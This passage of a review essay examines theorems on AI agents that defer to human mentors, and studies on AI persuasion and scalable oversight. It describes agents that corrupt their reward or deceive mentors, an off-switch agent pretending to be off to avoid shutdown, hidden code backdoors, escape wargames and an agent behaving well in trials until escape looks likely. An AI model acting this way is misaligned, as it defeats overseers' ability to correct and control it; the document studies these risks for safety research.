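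A car that can pull over safely can then wait for a remote operator to answer a question. But if the car is travelling at 30 metres per second when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, it cannot stop in time. It will reach the obstacle in about 1.3 seconds, so it must already be able to choose which way to swerve.

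## What the proofs require of the mentor

An operator who answers before the car reaches the obstacle helps only if the answer is safe. Some theorems assume a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake. Others guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. The table compares five of these theorems.

| Question | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | Ebtekar and Cohen | Plaut and colleagues |
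|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the theorem assume a safe mentor? | Yes | Only to make agent and mentor safe together | No, the mentor is a yardstick | Only to make agent and mentors safe together | No, the mentor is a yardstick |
| Must the mentor's policy be fixed? | Yes, one rule for each state | Yes, but the rule may use the whole history | Yes, but the rule may use the whole history | Yes, but the rule may use the whole history | Yes, one action for each state |
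| Must the mentor sometimes act optimally? | Yes, in every state | No | No | No | No |
| Must the agent's hypotheses include the mentor? | Yes | Yes, to match the mentor's performance | Yes | No | Yes, in a known policy class |
| Does the mentor respond before harm occurs? | Yes, by acting | Yes, by acting | Yes, by acting | Yes, by acting | Yes, by showing an action |
| Can the agent ask in any state it reaches? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

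The requirements in the last two rows are the same for every theorem, and they may be the hardest to meet in practice. The other requirements trade off against the agent's guaranteed performance. Kosoy assumes a mentor who is safe everywhere and sometimes optimal, which lets the agent approach the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues accept a mediocre mentor but guarantee only mediocre performance from the agent.

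### A mentor who sometimes slips

Suppose the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. An agent with zero regret is exactly as safe as this mentor, so it has about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe over a million steps. At one step per second, that takes less than twelve days. The theorems that compare the agent with the mentor still hold, but they offer no protection against this risk. A longer run reduces the risk the agent adds to the mentor's, but increases the mentor's own risk.

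Kosoy's agent has a different problem with slips. It delegates an action if, under some surviving hypothesis, the mentor would never take it. A realistic hypothesis about a person would give every action at least a tiny probability, because people sometimes press the wrong button. If all the hypotheses were realistic in this way, the agent would never delegate and would explore traps as an ordinary learner does. The delegation rule works only because the hypotheses describe a mentor who never slips.

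An agent that mostly follows its own plans is less exposed to a mentor's slips, since the mentor can slip only while acting. The Golden Handcuffs agent with a discount factor of 0.9 spends at most about 345,000 of its first million steps exploring under a mentor's control. At the same slip rate, the chance of a slip during those steps is at most about 29%. Over a billion steps, however, mentors could act for about 52 million exploratory steps and would be expected to slip about 52 times. The agent queries mentors less often over time but never stops, so any constant slip rate eventually leads to catastrophe.

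This calculation also assumes that the mentor is as reliable when the agent asks for help as at other times. But agents ask for help in unfamiliar states, where people probably make more mistakes.

### A mentor who changes

In the model that Plaut and colleagues use, the mentor's policy is fixed before the first step and gives one action for each state. A real person's policy isn't fixed like this, because people tire, learn and go on holiday. Suppose that late one evening the engineer at the bridge lets a 46-tonne lorry cross by mistake, and the bridge happens to hold. If the state was unfamiliar to the agent, it stores the engineer's answer and never deletes it. Whenever its learning algorithm later proposes letting a 46.05-tonne lorry cross, the agent finds a close match and opens the gate without asking the engineer, who may be fully alert by then.

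The assumption that the policy class contains the mentor's policy can also fail when the mentor improves. If the engineer later learns that the safe weight limit is lower than everyone thought, the record will contain both the old answers and the new ones, and no single limit will fit both.

A changing environment can make the mentor's old answers wrong even if the mentor stays the same. Cohen and Hutter point out that in such an environment, an action the mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there. This is one reason their models of the world and the mentor are allowed to use the whole history. A mentor's policy can then be "careful for the first eight hours, careless afterwards" or "act like Anna until step 500,000 and like Ben from then on".

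Policies that include a change of mentor, say from Anna to Ben, take longer to describe, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives them less weight. If the change adds 20 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about a million. The bound on queries for the imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's paper can grow like the fourth power of the inverse weight, so it could rise by a factor of about 10^24. Data on Anna also cannot show what Ben will do, however much of it the agent has.

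The model also can't represent some changes in the mentor. The history records actions, observations and rewards, but not who chose each action. A mentor might tire from answering many questions, or lose practice because the agent rarely asks. Two runs could then have identical histories while the mentor behaves differently in each. No policy in the model describes such a mentor unless the observations reveal the difference.

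Ebtekar and Cohen avoid modelling the mentors, and they allow several, each with a preset chance of being chosen for exploration. This suits a rota of staff better than a single mentor does, although the theorem needs all the mentors to be available throughout. Their regret bound compares the agent with the best mentor whose chance of being chosen is at least ε, and one term in the bound is proportional to 1/ε². With ten equally likely mentors instead of one, this term is 100 times larger. The agent can learn to perform like its best mentor, but its safety depends on the most careless one, because the guarantee against an event lapses once any mentor has caused it.

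### States the mentor would never have reached

A driving instructor may have an excellent record because they never skid. If a learning car gets into a skid and then asks for help, the instructor has to handle a situation they have never practised.

Kosoy's theorem rules this out by assuming that the mentor is sane in every state, including those the mentor would never enter alone. The agent can reach such states by taking only actions that the mentor might take. Suppose the mentor would take each of the agent's next 20 actions with probability 0.2. The mentor would follow that route about once in 100 trillion attempts, but the agent may follow it every time, because each step passes the safety check on its own. The mentor must still know what to do at the end of the route.

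The result by Plaut and colleagues on avoiding catastrophe has a related weakness, because it compares the agent's action with the mentor's in the states the agent visits. Suppose a car is in the middle of a skid from which the instructor would crash half the time. If the car also crashes half the time, it incurs no regret for that step.

The result on reward is stronger here, because its proof shows that the agent's path stays close to the one the mentor would have taken. An agent that only copies its mentor therefore stays mostly in situations where the mentor is competent, but an agent that looks for better plans than the mentor's loses this protection.

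The mentor also has to understand the state quickly enough. Plaut and colleagues imagine the mentor as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations, or as a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. In their model, the state stays fixed while the mentor considers each question, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to look up and take in the scene.

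### Acting compared with approving

The mentors in the table show or take an action of their own. Many real supervisors instead watch what the machine is about to do and stop it if the action looks dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen stress that their mentors need only know a safe action and don't have to recognize every catastrophic one.

The difference matters most for long plans. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 steps. Suppose one in a billion of them ends in disaster but looks harmless to the mentor. A mentor who knows a few hundred safe routines can stick to those and never encounter one of these disasters. Even a mentor who chose sequences at random would encounter one only about once in a billion attempts. But there are 100 billion of them, and an agent that searches for high reward might find one if disaster happens to score well, in which case a mentor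 who had to approve the plan would let it through.

Cohen and Hutter see this danger in relying on a supervisor who steps in. If the mentor in their design approved plans instead of acting, the assumptions of the proof would change.

Approval has an advantage where a good plan is easier to recognize than to find. For example, a clerk who can't guess the combination of a safe can still see whether the door has opened. In such cases, the mentor can help an agent do something the mentor couldn't do alone, and one of Kosoy's results uses this.

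### When the advice or the reward is corrupted

The conditions so far concern the mentor's judgement, but the agent itself could spoil the advice by deceiving the mentor, threatening them, or taking over the channel through which they answer. It could also change its own reward signal.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, Kosoy calls states where this has happened corrupt. In these states neither the reward nor the mentor's advice need mean anything. Kosoy assumes instead that the run starts in an uncorrupted state and that in every uncorrupted state

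- the mentor never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt state;
- the mentor never gives up long-run value, and with probability above ε takes a nearly optimal action;
- some action that is optimal to a close approximation is certain to keep the agent out of corrupt states.

The agent's hypotheses must also agree about the reward in any situation they all regard as uncorrupted. In the basic version, the agent has finitely many hypotheses, and one of them is correct.

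The proof turns corruption into an ordinary trap.

1. In each hypothesis, replace all the corrupt states with a single state that gives zero reward forever and has no exit.
2. In this altered world, the mentor meets the usual conditions, because they never enter the new trap. The earlier regret bound therefore applies.
3. The best policy for the altered world earns almost as much in the real one as any policy could, because staying uncorrupted costs almost nothing.
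4. The agent's regret in the real world is therefore again of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor.

If a delivery robot could rewrite its customer ratings so that they always read 1, those ratings would count as 0 in the altered world. Ignoring constants, a robot that looks 10,000 steps ahead has a regret of about 0.1. If the best possible reward is close to 1, its chance of corrupting the ratings early in the run is at most about 10%. This chance goes to zero as the horizon grows.

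MIRI's summary says that, under certain assumptions, nothing ever corrupts the reward or the advice, which is a stronger claim than this bound. MIRI also listed as a special case that the mentor cannot lead the agent into a corrupt state, but the 2017 definition includes the assumption that the mentor does not do so. MIRI added that the general protection against traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

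Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the mentor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. Real corruption also comes in degrees, while the definition divides states sharply in two. A mentor may be slightly flattered or misinformed long before their advice becomes useless.

### When the mentor cannot stop the disaster alone

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017) relaxes the assumption further. Suppose a chemical tank has a small chance of exploding every minute until somebody makes it safe. Every delay risks a permanent loss, so the earlier conditions would require the mentor to take the best course of action at once, and a mentor who already did that would have little need for the agent.

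The new model divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In a dangerous state, the mentor may depart from sane behaviour with probability up to δ at each step, and the catastrophe may occur at about the same rate. Apart from these lapses, the mentor must still avoid corrupt states and lasting losses. The mentor must also take the action of a policy that ends the danger with probability greater than ε. In safe states, all the old conditions apply.

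Let τ be the expected time that this policy needs to end the danger, and let α be 1 − γ, so that the agent looks about 1/α steps ahead. In the cases of most interest, where catastrophes would normally strike well within the agent's horizon and τ is much shorter than either, regret is at most of order

δ · τ^(1/4) · α^(−3/4)

Suppose the agent looks 100 million steps ahead and the danger takes 16 steps to end. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 when δ is 0.00000005. When δ is 0.000001, the slip rate from the earlier example, the bound is 2, which is above the maximum possible regret of 1. The theorem therefore allows for a mentor who makes mistakes in dangerous states, but only if the mistakes are extremely rare.

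In Kosoy's example, which is much like a combination lock, someone must enter a code of n binary digits to end the danger that a tank will explode. The mentor types and deletes digits at random but can recognize the right code once it is complete. Suppose the code has 30 digits and the tank has a one-in-10-million chance of exploding at each step. There are about a billion codes, so a mentor working alone has less than a 1% chance of finding the right one before the tank explodes. Someone who knew the code would need 31 steps and run a risk of about 3 in a million.

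The agent has a short list of candidate codes and can enter one, then delegate to the mentor. If the code is right, the mentor has at least an ε chance of confirming it. If it is wrong, the mentor almost always deletes a digit, and after enough deletions the agent drops that candidate. Kosoy lets δ shrink as codes get longer and shows that the agent's chance of catastrophe then goes to zero, while the mentor's goes to 1. However, the bound on the agent's chance falls slowly, like n^(−1/4) for an n-digit code, so even with a constant of 1 it reaches 10% only at 10,000 digits. The list also has to stay short, because trying a billion codes would take the agent as long as it takes the mentor.

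Kosoy compares this to a kind of agent Paul Christiano proposed, which does what its overseer would approve. Each partial code is like a plan that the mentor may accept or reject. The proof requires the mentor to reliably recognize the right plan and almost never confirm a wrong one, so a mentor who could be fooled by a wrong code would not meet its conditions.

The requirement for safe states is also stronger than it sounds. Kosoy explains that the agent must be able to bring the world into a state the mentor would endorse, without destroying much of value. After that, there must be no impending catastrophe that only the agent could prevent.

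### People in the role

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) let a person intervene while a program learned to play Atari games. They argued that for agents that learn without a model of the world, having a human ready to intervene was the only way at the time to prevent every catastrophe. As Ebtekar and Cohen describe the method, the human overseer blocks catastrophic actions at first, and a second program learns from those decisions and then takes over. The game-playing agent receives a negative reward for each action that the overseer flags.

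Nobody minds how often a program loses at Atari, so *Trial without Error* had to stipulate what counted as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level |

Saunders and colleagues chose these catastrophes because the overseer could avert them at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle only has to move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. The overseer therefore had to recognize an imminent catastrophe and choose an action that prevented it, but didn't need to be good at the game. Preventing the loss of a point would have been much harder, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the danger is obvious, no action can save the point.

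This makes the experiments a favourable test of human intervention. A person watching for imminent harm can stop a paddle, but a fatal dose of a slow poison looks harmless when someone gives it. The mentors in the theorems have to avoid both immediate and delayed catastrophes.

The other difficulty is the labour involved. Saunders and colleagues called constant human oversight "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms". If a person needed one second to judge each step, a million steps would take 278 hours, or about 35 eight-hour days. An agent that asked on only 11% of steps, as in the bridge example, would need about 31 hours of the mentor's time at the same pace. But a mentor who has been doing something else may need much longer than a second to understand each question.

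Training a program to do the blocking saves labour, but the agent is then only as safe as that program. If the agent proposes 10,000 catastrophic actions during training and the blocker misses one in a thousand, ten catastrophes get through. The blocker also has to generalize from the person's decisions to new situations, a problem the theorems solve with assumptions about priors or similarity.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies the simplest kind of supervision, an emergency stop. A machine that is stopped learns that its behaviour was unacceptable, but not what it should have done. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground. When trained only to avoid interventions, it learned to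 stay in the air.

How much the machine can learn depends on which actions the supervisor stops. Suppose it passes through ten states with three possible actions in each, which allows 59,049 fixed policies. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy avoids intervention. If the supervisor objects to just one action in one state, two thirds of the policies avoid intervention, and many of them may be useless. A mentor who showed the right action in each state would identify the best policy with ten answers.

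Pronovost and colleagues propose combining interventions with an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task. The machine receives −1 for each intervention and a penalty for departing from the earlier policy. They prove that the optimal policy under this scheme never leads to more frequent interventions than the earlier policy. In their experiments, the combined method improved on the earlier policy across a broad range of supervisors. Avoiding interventions alone worked well with informative supervisors but worse as their signals weakened. Some of the tests included a delay for human reaction time.

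Their analysis also shows why a supervisor not stopping an action is weak evidence that the action is safe. An action may never trigger a stop itself and still lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. The learner can discover this from later stops, provided it survives them. In their procedure, the supervisor can press the stop button only after the learner has acted and the world has moved to its next state. The stop ends the attempt, and the learner starts another. None of the five theorems in the table allows this order of events, because if the action was catastrophic, the stop comes one step too late.

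## Can humans be mentors to agents more capable than themselves?

The theorems require the mentor to be safe, but most don't require it to be good at the task. A person might therefore be able to mentor an agent far more capable than themselves. This is worthwhile only if the agent can outperform its mentor and the safety guarantee still holds when it does.

### How far an agent can outperform its mentor

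The agents on the two routes come with very different promises about performance.

| Agent | What its designers proved about performance | How it could outperform its mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | It earns nearly as much reward as the mentor | Only by accident |
| Cohen and Hutter | Its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's | By exploiting patterns it is almost certain of |
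| Ebtekar and Cohen | It has sublinear regret against whichever mentor would do best from the current situation | By combining the strengths of several mentors, and by familiar-looking plans of its own |
| Kosoy | It approaches the best possible reward | By always choosing the best of the actions the mentor might take |

The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed copies its mentor's weaknesses as well as strengths. If the mentor is a doctor who gives 90% of patients the best treatment and the other 10% a harmless but slower one, the agent learns to do the same. It would do this even if the records showed that the second group took longer to recover, because its algorithm doesn't use rewards.

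Kosoy's agent could do better with the same doctor if the doctor sometimes gives those patients the faster treatment. The agent can then learn to give it every time. A smaller ε, the mentor's minimum chance of acting optimally, means a longer wait. With two actions and everything else equal, if ε drops from 0.1 to 0.0001, the agent must look about 830 times as far ahead to get the same regret bound. The theorem doesn't apply if there is even one state in which the doctor would never choose the best treatment.

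Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent could combine its mentors' strengths. If one pilot is good in storms and another is good at landing, an agent that matched the better pilot from each point onwards could end up flying better than either.

In general, Cohen and Hutter prove only that their pessimistic agent ends up at least as good as its mentor, but in their coin-flipping example it must do better. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor, who chooses each half the time, has a value of 0.75. The agent provably chooses heads more than half the time, so its value is higher.

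1. From some step onwards, the agent's discounted reward must stay close to 0.75 or above it, whatever moment one starts counting from.
2. Start counting at a step where the agent chooses tails, and suppose that heads never gets ahead of tails from there. The best the agent can then do is alternate, beginning with tails.
3. Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight, so the opening tails costs more than the heads after it makes up. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating is worth only about 0.737.
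4. Heads must therefore get ahead within a limited number of steps, which is 48 for this discount factor. Repeating the argument shows that heads makes up at least about 51% of all choices in the long run.

The proof guarantees an average reward of about 0.755, while an agent that always chose heads would earn 1. The pessimistic agent would probably come much closer to 1 than to 0.755, but nobody has proved this.

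For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter can offer only an informal argument. They ask how often people fail to exploit a pattern that, given what they have seen, is 99% likely to be real, and hesitantly answer "very often". A 99% pessimistic agent with a broad set of world-models should be able to exploit such patterns.

However, the safety theorem requires far more pessimism than 99%. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that takes 20 bits to describe, the agent could ignore only one part in a hundred billion of its beliefs. An agent this pessimistic can still become sure enough of patterns that keep recurring. Suppose it is undecided about whether a pattern is real, and each observation is twice as likely if the pattern is real. Seven observations make the agent 99% sure, and 37 make it sure enough for the stricter setting. A very pessimistic agent might therefore still find many regularities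 that people overlook.

But no number of observations will reassure it about an action that nobody has tried.

### What the mentor's repertoire excludes

An agent that may do only what its mentor might do can still perform much better than the mentor usually does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes limiting the agent's total divergence from a trusted person, measured in nats. If the person would achieve some result in a fraction p of runs, an agent can achieve it in every run with a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 20 nats therefore lets the agent routinely perform as well as the person would in their best run out of 485 million. The paper accordingly refers to "decently-superhuman performance", but acknowledges that it has no way to reach the best performance possible.

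The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If the trusted person has a one in 485 million chance of causing a disaster that happens to score well, a budget of 20 nats lets the agent cause it every time. A budget of 10 nats would limit the chance of this disaster to about one half, but it would also prevent the agent from reliably reproducing the person's rarest successes. Whatever its size, the budget completely rules out only behaviour that the person would never show.

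The excluded strategies include any that no human would try, whether brilliant or terrible. Cohen and Hutter prove a corollary about their agent, titled "Change is useless", which covers any event that has never happened and that a computer can recognize easily enough. With the same high probability as in the safety theorem, the agent assigns a value of zero to every plan from the moment the event occurs. It therefore has no reason to disable a power station for the first time in history, or to give a new vaccine unless a mentor has already given it.

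Mentors can widen an agent's options by trying new actions first. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. With human mentors, the pace of innovation would depend on what people are willing and able to do. An agent could refine a surgical technique after a surgeon had performed it, but it could not try a technique that required more dexterity than any surgeon has.

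These limits fit Cohen's doubt about how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. In an informal account accompanying his paper with Hutter, he expected more pessimistic agents to need more observations before acting for themselves and to be less likely to exceed human performance. In a comment on that account, Rohin Shah likened pessimism to proposals that penalize an agent for large impacts on the world. Shah doubted that any such method, designed without reference to human values, could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

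The agents that are safest in theory are thus the ones with the least room to outperform people. An agent that only copies its mentor is unlikely to become more capable than the mentor, so whether humans can mentor superhuman agents is a pressing question mainly for agents that make their own plans and call on a person when those plans look risky.

### Why a less capable mentor might be enough

The safety theorem for the pessimistic agent holds whether the agent or the mentor is more capable. Its bound on the probability that the agent is the first to cause a catastrophe depends only on the agent's level of pessimism and the prior weights of two world-models. If these values are the same, an agent that plans a thousand moves ahead has the same bound as one that plans ten.

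The mentor must still never cause the catastrophe, but this is easier for a person than understanding the agent's plans. For example, a strong amateur can take over from a chess program in the middle of a game without knowing why the program made its last ten moves or whether its plan would have worked. In a quiet position, any of a dozen solid moves will keep the game going, and an amateur can find one.

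Stopping is a safe action for many agents. A person can shut an agent down without understanding what it was trying to achieve, as long as the system it controls can safely be left alone.

There is also some reason to hope that the Golden Handcuffs agent would not try to manipulate its mentor. It usually plans as if it would never have to yield, so it expects to gain nothing by changing what a mentor would do after a hand-over. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing, and so has no reason to protect the switch. They acknowledge that if the off-switch agent learns that its operators expect the switch to work and would scrap it otherwise, it may pretend to be off when they press it. It might then try to persuade people or gain power to avoid losing reward. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because its low expectations trigger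 the hand-over, but they have not proved that it is.

### Where a less capable mentor could fail

A strong chess program will enter a sharp position, where 29 of 30 legal moves may lose, if the position offers good winning chances. An amateur who takes over there may be unable to find a safe move, just as a driving instructor who has never practised a skid may be unable to recover from one.

An agent could also make an old safety routine dangerous. Suppose it has run a chemical plant for a year and has gradually rearranged the flows between its tanks to save energy. Something unfamiliar happens, and the agent calls the duty engineer. Closing the main valve has always been the safe response, but with the new flows it might raise the pressure in a tank that used to be empty. Even a careful engineer could then cause an explosion by following the old routine.

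Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe in situations they inherit. Staying safe probably gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can change more of its surroundings and find effective arrangements that are harder for a person to understand.

Speed is another difficulty. Suppose an agent that controls a computer network takes 1,000 actions a second and asks no more than √t questions in its first t steps. Its query rate goes to zero, as the theorems require. But a billion steps take only about 11.6 days and could produce up to 31,600 questions, an average of one every 32 seconds, day and night. The questions could come even faster at the beginning, with up to 245 in the first minute. The agent could pause until the mentor answers, but only if the network can run without it in the meantime.

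A large team might keep up with the agent's questions, but each member would have only seconds to understand a situation that was unfamiliar to a faster and more capable system. Slowing the agent to human speed would solve this problem but remove much of the advantage of using it.

### Whether an agent could sway its mentor

An agent that talks to people can also change what they do. The safety theorems offer little protection against this because they concern unprecedented events, and mentors who discuss their work will already have persuaded people. An agent's pessimism about new kinds of events therefore wouldn't stop it from being unusually persuasive.

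Conversational AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

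In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, while the debaters moved them by 8.3. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and an AI system raised over three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did.

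These participants were survey volunteers, not mentors. Most had no special training, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. They were forming opinions about policy, whereas an engineer deciding whether to open a valve has instruments to consult. The AI systems were following instructions to persuade, so the experiments show what such systems can do but not what they would do unprompted. However, Hackenburg and colleagues list as one risk that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

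Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. A mentor who relied on an agent's description of the situation might have just as much trouble telling whether it was misleading.

The other finding suggests limiting the length and speed of an AI system's messages as a precaution. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the best human group disappeared. Training the humans helped much less. Debaters who spent eight hours with a tool that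 showed them how the AI system would have argued did only 1 point better than before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Designers could therefore limit how much an agent may say when it asks for help. In the theorems, a question consists only of the state, so the agent has no need to argue. But a limit would still leave the agent considerable influence, since even the slowed-down AI system was as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The agent's actions also determine much of what its mentor sees.

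When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion caused by AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting changes in opinion, but less so about a mentor who has to act within minutes.

### Helping the mentor with other AI systems

The main reply to these worries is that people will not have to do the job alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors, human or artificial, supervise more capable systems. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. In another, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

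Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They had language models play four games, each between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it.

- In Mafia, five villagers discuss which player among them is secretly eliminating the others. The villagers are the Guards.
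- In Debate, two models argue for opposing answers over three rounds, and a judge, who is the Guard, picks one. Where the question is about an article, the judge can't read it.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program. The program must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard has to notice that something is wrong.
- In Wargames, a fictional AI system tries to escape from its company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model decides what happens.

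Engels and colleagues rated every model in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The chance that a Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten times out of eleven. They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and fitted lines to the results. From the lines, they estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system to be controlled is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. They assumed that the designers split the job into however many stages gave the best odds.

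| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight | How skill changed with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters hardly did |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both improved, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both improved, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did |

The much better figure for debate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. More encouragingly, on a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions and on two of the three other sets, better judges chose more accurately, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On the remaining set, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

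The Backdoor Code results are also less alarming than the 10% estimate. More capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors were no harder to detect when a more capable model had written them. In the games the researchers ran, even the best Houdinis did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate depends heavily on the fitted lines.

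The games leave out much of what would matter with a real mentor. No human took part. The models acted deceptively because they were told to, and the backdoors were often simple enough for a person to spot. Debate also assumes that the two debaters sincerely oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The models were from early 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

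A deeper mismatch is that the supervisor in Debate and Backdoor Code evaluates what a more capable system has produced. The argument for human mentors was that they need only act safely and don't have to evaluate a superhuman plan. An assistant for a mentor in the theorems would need to help find a safe action in a situation that neither the agent nor the human has seen before. The mentor would then have to decide whether to trust the assistant's suggestion, which again requires evaluation.

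### Average success and near-zero failure

The percentages in the table are average success rates, but the theorems require a much stricter standard. For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 dangerous hand-overs, a mentor could fail only about once in 100,000 hand-overs. Engels and colleagues cite similar American standards in other industries, which call for fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and damage to a nuclear reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

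Working in stages can help a great deal when the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard leads an equally able Houdini by 1,500 points, skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and the system to be controlled is 2,000 points above the first Guard in general ability. In a single stage, Houdini is 500 points ahead and the Guard wins about 5% of the time. With ten stages of 200 points each, the Guard is 1,300 points ahead in each stage, and the whole chain succeeds with probability about 99.4%.

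That is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still more than one in 200, in a game where the Guard would beat an equally able opponent thousands of times in a row. The calculation also treats the stages as independent. If an early stage let through a subtly unreliable model, that model would be the Guard in the next stage. When the game favours Houdini, a single stage is best.

The failures also add up over time. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life as the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing, the half-life is 69 rounds. At the failure rates estimated for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, it is less than one round.

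Even measuring a failure rate near zero is difficult. Each pair of models played 50 wargames. If a Guard had won all 50, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 cases, a researcher would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A capable agent trying to escape could also behave well throughout the trials and wait until it expected to succeed.

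Some researchers aim for guarantees instead of averages. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that supervises an agent while it works, without changing how developers train it. It combines conformal methods from statistics with rules for cautious agents, which theorists first developed for small worlds with finitely many states. Standard conformal methods use test cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error rate below a chosen level. The new cases must resemble the test cases, and n test cases can't support a useful guarantee below a rate of about 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 would therefore take about 100,000 representative cases. This kind of result suits a mentor better than an average score does, but it is weakest in unfamiliar states because they don't resemble the test cases.

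These results show that supervision becomes harder as the capability gap grows, that some arrangements suit the supervisor much better than others, and that published success rates are far below what the theorems assume. They don't show that AI assistance can't produce an adequate mentor.

### A guardrail without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of helper, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would account for uncertainty. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a separate agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

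Such a guardrail could be as fast and as capable as the agent it watches. The hope is that a system without goals would have no reason to flatter, deceive or outwait the people who use it. If that is right, the guardrail would avoid the problems of speed and influence that make it doubtful that humans can serve as mentors.

The obvious objection is that this moves the trust from a person to another AI system. Somebody would have to establish that the guardrail has no goals, including ones its developers didn't intend, and that its probabilities are right in situations nobody has seen. To keep the total risk over a million actions below 1%, the guardrail could block every action with more than a one in 100 million chance of causing harm. Checking estimates that small by experiment alone would take about 300 million actions without harm.

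A threshold that strict would also bring back the pessimistic agent's main weakness, because the guardrail would block nearly every unprecedented action, including many useful ones. If it gave a weight of one in a million to a theory in which a new action was certain to be fatal, it would have to block that action. A looser threshold would allow more innovation but also more risk.

Moving the trust to a guardrail may still be worthwhile, because developers can study a guardrail more freely than a human mentor or an ambitious agent. They can ask it the same question many times, examine its theories, and compare its forecasts with what happens, without letting it act on anything. This advantage depends on the guardrail only making predictions, and on people not connecting it to a program that acts on its answers.

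A guardrail can block an action without selecting another, so when stopping is dangerous, someone or something still has to decide what the agent does next.
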